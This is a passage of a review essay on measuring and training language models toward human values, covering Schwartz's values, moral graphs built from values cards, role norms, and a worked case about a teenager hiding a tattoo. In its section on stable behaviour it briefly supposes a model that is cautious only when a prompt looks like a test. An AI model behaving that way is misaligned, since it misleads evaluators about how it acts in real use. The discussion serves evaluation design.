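The studies tested different models, but that probably doesn't explain why stimulation is at the top of one list and near the bottom of another. The World Values Survey wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's values, so the researchers who used it had to decide which values each question relates to. When they later tried to change two models' values, all the reported shifts in stimulation were multiples of one-eighth, while most other values moved by amounts like 0.652. This suggests that only a couple of questions count towards stimulation. If so, stimulation could top a model's ranking because the model answered two questions favourably, perhaps about adventure.

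Benevolence ranks near the top in one study and near the bottom in another, possibly because of the tasks used. An agent that manages bookings or databases has few opportunities to be kind to friends. When Dong and colleagues scored agents on moral foundations instead, care or loyalty came first for 11 of the 14 models, and on a list of everyday life values, family loyalty was in the top two for ten. These results suggest that a low benevolence ranking doesn't mean the models lack benevolence.

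Security and self-direction did well in both of the last two studies, which is stronger evidence than either study alone. For the other values, a claim such as "this model puts benevolence first" means little without the name of the test. A developer can still use any one of these tests to compare a model before and after training, because many of the test's quirks will affect both measurements. Comparing the model's profile with a human population's is much riskier.

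### Is stable behaviour enough?

One could reply that developers needn't care what a model "really" values. If a chatbot reliably gives cautious financial advice, its users are protected regardless of what happens inside it. Shen and colleagues similarly use "values" and "actions" only as terms for what they measure. *Do LLMs Have Values?* concludes that they do, but it defines a model's values as a stable structure of preferences across contexts, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

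A developer can test a model's values without first settling whether it has convictions or feelings, but would have to observe more of its behaviour than people may expect. Suppose one chatbot warns users whenever they could lose a lot of money, and another warns them whenever they mention savings. Both would pass a test made up of questions about savings, but if a user planned to remortgage her house to buy shares, only the first would warn her. Which chatbot really values security is therefore a practical question about what each would do in cases that nobody has tried.

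The same goes for a model that is cautious only when a prompt looks like a test, because it behaves the same way in every test but differently in use. Stability across repeated runs is therefore the least informative kind, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's nearly identical rankings illustrate. It is more important to test whether the behaviour persists when the topic, format, conversation length and software change, and whether it changes when it should, so that a chatbot does not urge caution about a five-dollar raffle ticket.

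### A minimum set of tests

Developers should define success before they look at any results. Khan and colleagues recommend preregistering the plan, as many social scientists do, because anyone with enough test formats to choose from can find one that gives the desired answer.

A questionnaire should come in several formats, with the options in both orders, answers as numbers and as words, and versions with and without a neutral choice. The developer then compares the model before and after training within each format. Suppose the scores for security look like this:

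| Format | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 3.6 | 4.6 | +1.0 |
| Reversed order | 4.4 | 4.5 | +0.1 |
| Answers in words | 3.8 | 4.8 | +1.0 |
| No neutral choice | 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.2 |

The average gain is about 0.6, but scores barely changed in two formats, and reversing the options changed the untrained model's score by 0.8. The training may have taught the model how to answer one style of question. Gains of 0.5 to 0.7 in every format would be stronger evidence that it has the intended values, even with the same average.

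The test should put the model in situations it hasn't seen, not just reword the training examples. If those examples were about money and health, the test could use travel, home repairs and childcare, with requests that never mention safety. Some situations should set security against a value it conflicts with, such as stimulation, and some should involve so little risk that a warning would be unnecessary. If the model will work as an agent, the test should also have it carry out tasks in the harness that customers will use.

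An evaluator that played no part in training should score the responses, and people should check at least a hundred of them without knowing which model wrote them. If the evaluator's scores show a large gain that the people can't see, the developer should go with the people's judgement. The developer must also not use this evaluator to choose between versions of the model. Dong and colleagues warn against turning value tests into targets for optimisation, and picking the best of twenty versions by test score makes the test a target even if the score is never used in training. To guard against this, the developer can hold back a final set of test situations and use it only once.

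## Whether abstract universal values are the right target

Some critics would object to training a model toward universal values even if a developer had perfect labels and a method that moved the model exactly to its target profile. They think a short list of such values leaves out too much of what matters when a chatbot answers a particular person.

### What "benevolence" leaves open

Tzeng and Dignum describe a factory that pollutes a region but also brings jobs. One person defends it because jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both appeal to self-transcendence, so training a model to support that value wouldn't determine which side it should take. Tzeng and Dignum consider Schwartz's theory a good starting point, but think it takes much more to link such abstract values to behaviour.

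A defender of abstract values can reply that they are useful because they are abstract. Schwartz defines a value as something that holds across situations, and a principle broad enough to cover both a factory and a funeral can't be specific about either. The model can fill in the details because it has learned from descriptions of many situations in which people were kind or cautious.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) accept in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that this could work, but they worry that the details would stay hidden inside the model. Nobody could then check which idea of kindness the model uses, or whether that idea is good or just the average of its training text.

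They therefore want more specific values as the target. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. When you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you need one that is open, and you want one where the two of you can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something you cherish about friendship.

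On this definition, researchers can find out people's values by asking what they pay attention to when they choose. Klingefjord and colleagues record the answers on a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Honesty, for example, becomes several cards, because one person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are. All three might rate "honesty" highly on Schwartz's survey and still want different replies from a chatbot. Even the thousands of values that Anthropic's researchers collected from conversations are short labels without this detail.

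### Building a moral graph

A set of cards doesn't determine which card to use when they conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues solve this with a "moral graph", a network in which arrows point from one card to a wiser one. They build it like this:

1. A participant picks a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and suggests what the reply should consider.
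2. An interviewer based on GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, the interviewer asks what good thing the rule protects, or asks for a personal story.
3. The interviewer turns the answers into a card, which the participant can correct. A program merges cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one card to another in a particular context, and participants judge whether that person became wiser.
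5. If a majority says yes, the program draws an arrow to the wiser card for that context.
6. The program ranks the cards with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages.

One value is "wiser" than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other there, because it clarifies what was important about the other value or balances that value with other concerns. In the homework case, participants accepted igniting curiosity as wiser than instilling discipline, since both are meant to produce a sense of achievement and curiosity may do so more effectively. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because these are different goods.

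PageRank gives a card more credit when the cards pointing to it also score well. With the settings usual for web pages, the formula is

score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ score(u) / (number of arrows leaving u)

where the sum runs over every card u with an arrow to v. Suppose three cards each point to card A, and A points to card B. The first three score 0.15 each. A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53, and B scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60. B wins with one arrow, although A has three.

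This makes sense if B really improves on A, because everyone who moved to A would then have reason to move on to B. It also gives weight to the insight of a few experienced people, which an average would hide. But a single doubtful arrow can decide the winner, because B receives all of A's support even if the story about A and B misled its readers.

### What 500 Americans thought of it

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process on 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Besides the homework problem, participants could choose a Christian girl's question about abortion or a question about the weapons used in the riot of January 6, 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of arrows.

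Participants liked the process. Nearly all of them (97%) produced a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. Those who began with an ideological slogan felt no less represented than the others. Participants also saw their own card placed between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% found its position fair. An appendix describes this result as people endorsing the wiser card over their own, but that is a stronger claim, because someone can find a ranking fair without agreeing with it.

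The results gave some sign that relevant experience counts. Among 60 participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". That card rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one card in one scenario.

Participants were also about as likely to vote for cards written for a different request (38.3%) as for cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. Another possible explanation is that the cards are vaguer than they look, so many of them fit almost any request.

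The stories are probably the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 writes them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers don't yet know how much a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by writing equally persuasive stories for the opposite move.

The interviews can lose information too. One participant, an evangelising Christian, ended up with a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for fellow Christians, but the card does not include that condition. When the participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own, the interviewer replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. That reply is hard to reconcile with a graph meant to guide a chatbot that everyone uses.

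The study shows that people accept a moral graph as the target, but not that they would prefer a chatbot trained on one, because the researchers had not yet trained such a model when the study came out. They also expect that some conflicts, especially over power, will have no wiser value that both sides accept. For those cases, they suggest separate models or a vote.

### Values in situations

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, argue that values take on their concrete meaning in situations. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how a person's social position affects what they know. A situation in their sense includes the user's experiences and mood, the surrounding culture, and the AI system, including its tone.

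They describe three things that vary between situations. People interpret a value differently, so one group hears hate speech where another hears a political opinion. The actions that serve a value also vary. If fairness means protecting the worst-off, a bank should be especially careful not to lend to people who can't repay, and a hospital not to miss a diagnosis. People also rank values differently, for instance when they weigh protection from hate speech against free speech.

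Arzberger and colleagues conclude from this that fixing a value's concrete meaning before a situation arises is very difficult and perhaps impossible. Their own fairness example suggests a milder conclusion, because the bank and the hospital act differently but both apply one principle, protecting the worst-off, to different facts. If fairness had no meaning beyond each situation, nobody could recognise both as cases of fairness.

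They also concede that situations have much in common and that developers needn't treat each one separately. The rest of the objection still matters to anyone who uses Schwartz's list. A label of +1 for security doesn't record whose security is at stake, who is asking, or what would make them safer. Arzberger and colleagues propose that annotators record such details along with their judgements, and that systems adapt to the user's situation during use. This would improve the labels but require far more personal information, which some users will reasonably refuse to give.

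### The charge of monism

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object more directly to Schwartz's theory, which they call individualistic and "ultimately monistic". They prefer accounts from anthropology in which values form within particular societies.

Their main study is a review of alignment research. They started from four highly cited papers, mostly on training models with human feedback, and collected 576 papers that cite them. They kept the 94 that deal substantially with value alignment, and at least two of the researchers read each one.

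| Finding | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe "values" | 79% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Don't refer to the values of any specific group of people | 91% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% |

This is strong criticism of the field, but it mostly supports the researchers who work with Schwartz's list, because they at least define the values they use and separate them from preferences. The sample also ends in 2024 and was built by following citations from research on preference training, so it is weak evidence about the newer work on value lists.

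Smart and colleagues define monism as the view that a single value, such as happiness, explains the worth of everything else, and pluralism as the view that several things are good in themselves. They classify Schwartz as a monist because, in his theory, people resolve conflicts between values by ranking them by importance. But ranking values doesn't reduce them to one. A woman may put her children before her music without loving both for the sake of some third thing. Each of Schwartz's ten values has a different goal, which makes him a pluralist by Smart and colleagues' own definition.

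The distinction is evidently hard to apply. When Smart and colleagues judged whether papers were monist or pluralist, they agreed only 54% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.22). They report average agreement of around 85%, but the 15 questions in their table average about 70%. They agreed on whether a paper defines values at all for 75% of papers, so the 79% is approximate. They acknowledge that such nuanced questions are hard to reduce to two or three answers.

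The charge does apply to BaseAlign, which reduces the ten scores to a single distance, so a model can make up for a loss on universalism with a gain on achievement. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain why this can go wrong. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider the two equal. A single score can't represent that, because two options either get the same score or one scores higher.

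Schwartz measures values by asking individuals, but many of the values they report, such as conformity, tradition and benevolence, concern living with other people. A survey of individuals still misses rules that belong to an institution. For example, a doctor keeps a patient's secrets because the profession requires it, regardless of how much the doctor personally cares about privacy.

### Norms for a role

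The doctor's example resembles the alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general chatbot should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with hospitals. Nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole person and speaking up for patients, and physicians on diagnosis and treatment, although both professions share ethical principles. A developer who averaged the two groups' preferences could lose this difference and build a system that suits neither job.

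Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already do something similar without describing it that way. Annotators who compare two responses usually judge how well each one follows instructions or avoids harm, not which one they would enjoy, so their choices are evidence about a standard of good assistance.

In this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user values. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and allows the user's values to change without manipulating them. It may also try to talk someone out of acting in anger, and may refuse to harm others.

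Their argument is mainly against the view that AI should satisfy preferences. It also counts against copying people's value priorities, because people don't always want from an assistant what they want from life, as the survey by Shen and colleagues showed.

People may fail to agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms people *would* agree to, or build separate systems for groups that disagree, as long as each system has little effect on outsiders. Where the effects are serious, they expect people to agree on at least minimum safety standards. This helps less when people also disagree about what counts as harm to others. Li adds that how well such negotiations work could depend on whether a society has the institutions to hold them, which may put poorer communities at a disadvantage.

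Defenders of basic values can also reply that general chatbots are only a few years old, whereas medicine has had centuries to work out what a doctor owes a patient. Whoever writes norms for chatbots will have to give reasons, and those reasons will often be values such as safety, independence or kindness. Role norms also aren't right simply because a society accepts them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise when they note that many social norms are oppressive. People therefore need some values from outside a role to criticise its norms.

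### Different kinds of value

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that human values come in psychologically different kinds. A favourite flavour of sweet and a religious ban on pork both affect what someone eats, but the person will happily trade away the sweet and may refuse to eat pork at any price. Values also differ in how quickly they change with age, how much people exaggerate them in public, and how well they predict a person's other values.

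Miller criticizes utility theory, which records only how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Schwartz's list of values improves on this by separating tradition from hedonism, but its single label for tradition covers both a commandment and a family recipe. A user who asks for help with a dinner menu might welcome a change to the recipe but be appalled by a suggestion that departs from the commandment.

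A capable model could plausibly learn such differences from text without anyone labelling them, and extra labels would take a lot of work when annotators already struggle with ten. But developers would still have to check what the model has learned, and they are unlikely to test for kinds of value they haven't thought of. Even a developer who never uses these kinds as training labels could easily write a few test questions about vows, taboos and mere tastes.

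### A tattoo at a family wedding

These disagreements are easier to judge in a single case. A 17-year-old got a small tattoo on her arm ten days ago. Her parents' religion forbids tattoos, and she asks a chatbot how to hide it at a cousin's wedding on Saturday. The chatbot could reply in one of three ways:

- **Tips:** It recommends a dress with sleeves or some concealing make-up.
- **Tips with care:** It recommends sleeves, warns that make-up could infect skin that hasn't healed, and asks whether she would like help thinking about how to tell her parents one day.
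- **Refusal:** It declines to help her hide the tattoo and urges her to respect her parents' faith.

The target profile here is the main BaseAlign target, and distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The labels below are one reasonable reading, in which achievement means that the reply completes the task.

| | Target | Tips | Tips with care | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
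| Achievement | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Conformity | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Tradition | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Benevolence | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Universalism | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other three values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Distance** | | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The careful reply wins narrowly, followed by the refusal and then the plain tips, but this order could easily change. If the refusal also urged her to be honest, a labeller could give it +1 for benevolence, which includes honesty on Schwartz's list, and it would tie with the careful reply. If the target were instead based on her parents' priorities (security, conformity, tradition and benevolence at 1, the rest at 0), the refusal would win, with a distance of 3 from the target compared with 6 and 8 for the other two replies.

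A developer with a moral graph would first look for a matching context, such as "when a young person is keeping something from their parents". The winning card might direct the model's attention to what she fears will happen and to chances for an honest conversation when she is ready. This also leads to the careful reply, but a reader can inspect the reasons for it. The danger is a careless match. "Religious Adherence" concerns the *user's* beliefs, and she has mentioned only her parents', so a program that matched on the word "religion" could end up preaching to her.

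Under role norms, the answer depends on what kind of system she is using. A general assistant works for her, and hiding a tattoo at a wedding does little harm to anyone else, so the assistant should help and mention the infection risk. It might offer to talk about her parents but wouldn't insist. A school's homework tutor could tell her that it doesn't help with this. Her parents might object that they have a stake in how chatbots treat minors, and the norms would be hardest to negotiate on this point.

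All three approaches can lead to the careful reply, but different changes to the case would alter it.

| Change to the case | Target profile | Moral graph | Role norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adopts the parents' priorities | The refusal wins | No change | No change, unless parents help set the norms |
| The girl says she shares her parents' faith | No change to the target | A card about faith applies | The assistant takes her faith into account |
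| The chatbot is a homework tutor | No change to the target | No change, unless a context mentions it | The tutor declines |

Knowing that the parents value tradition wouldn't settle much either. In My Jewish Learning's *Ask the Ethicist*, a Jewish reader with several tattoos asks whether to keep hiding them from older relatives. The column answers that Jewish law doesn't strictly require the reader to hide them or to tell. Some relatives object because of the Torah's prohibition, and others because tattoos remind them of the Holocaust. These are the different kinds of value Miller means. A relative who fears breaking a commandment and one who is grieving need different conversations, but a profile might record both objections as tradition.

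### Using them together

The approaches are partly compatible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count moral graph elicitation among the methods that move towards their goal, because it collects principles for giving assistance. Researchers from both projects later co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues for "thick" models of value. Li explains that a thick value includes enough information to judge whether it deserves to be a norm, while a thin one comes with little justification. For instance, a developer who knows only that users choose to scroll for hours cannot tell whether that choice reflects a real interest or an addiction.

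A sensible combination would start with role norms, because they determine whom the system serves and what it must never do, which a profile of ten scores can't specify. Within those limits, values cards could describe what the model should pay attention to in common situations. The girl's request would pass the norms for a general assistant, and a card would prompt the question about her parents. If a card and a norm conflicted, the norm should take precedence, since the people the norm protects may not have taken part in the interviews.

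Basic values would then be more useful for checking the chatbot than for rewarding it. Suppose a developer labelled 1,000 replies to teenagers with religious parents and found that 900 opposed tradition and almost none supported it. Opposing tradition might be right in any one conversation, but the pattern could reveal a bias that nobody would notice from a single reply about a tattoo, and the developer could look for the card or norm behind it. Rewarding support for tradition would be a cruder remedy, because it would also favour the refusal in cases like hers.

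This arrangement takes more work to build than a list of ten numbers. The 500 Americans produced 100 arrows for just three requests, and each new kind of product would need its own norms. A developer could start with situations where a wrong answer does the most damage, such as medical decisions or conversations with minors, and rely on general norms of assistance elsewhere.
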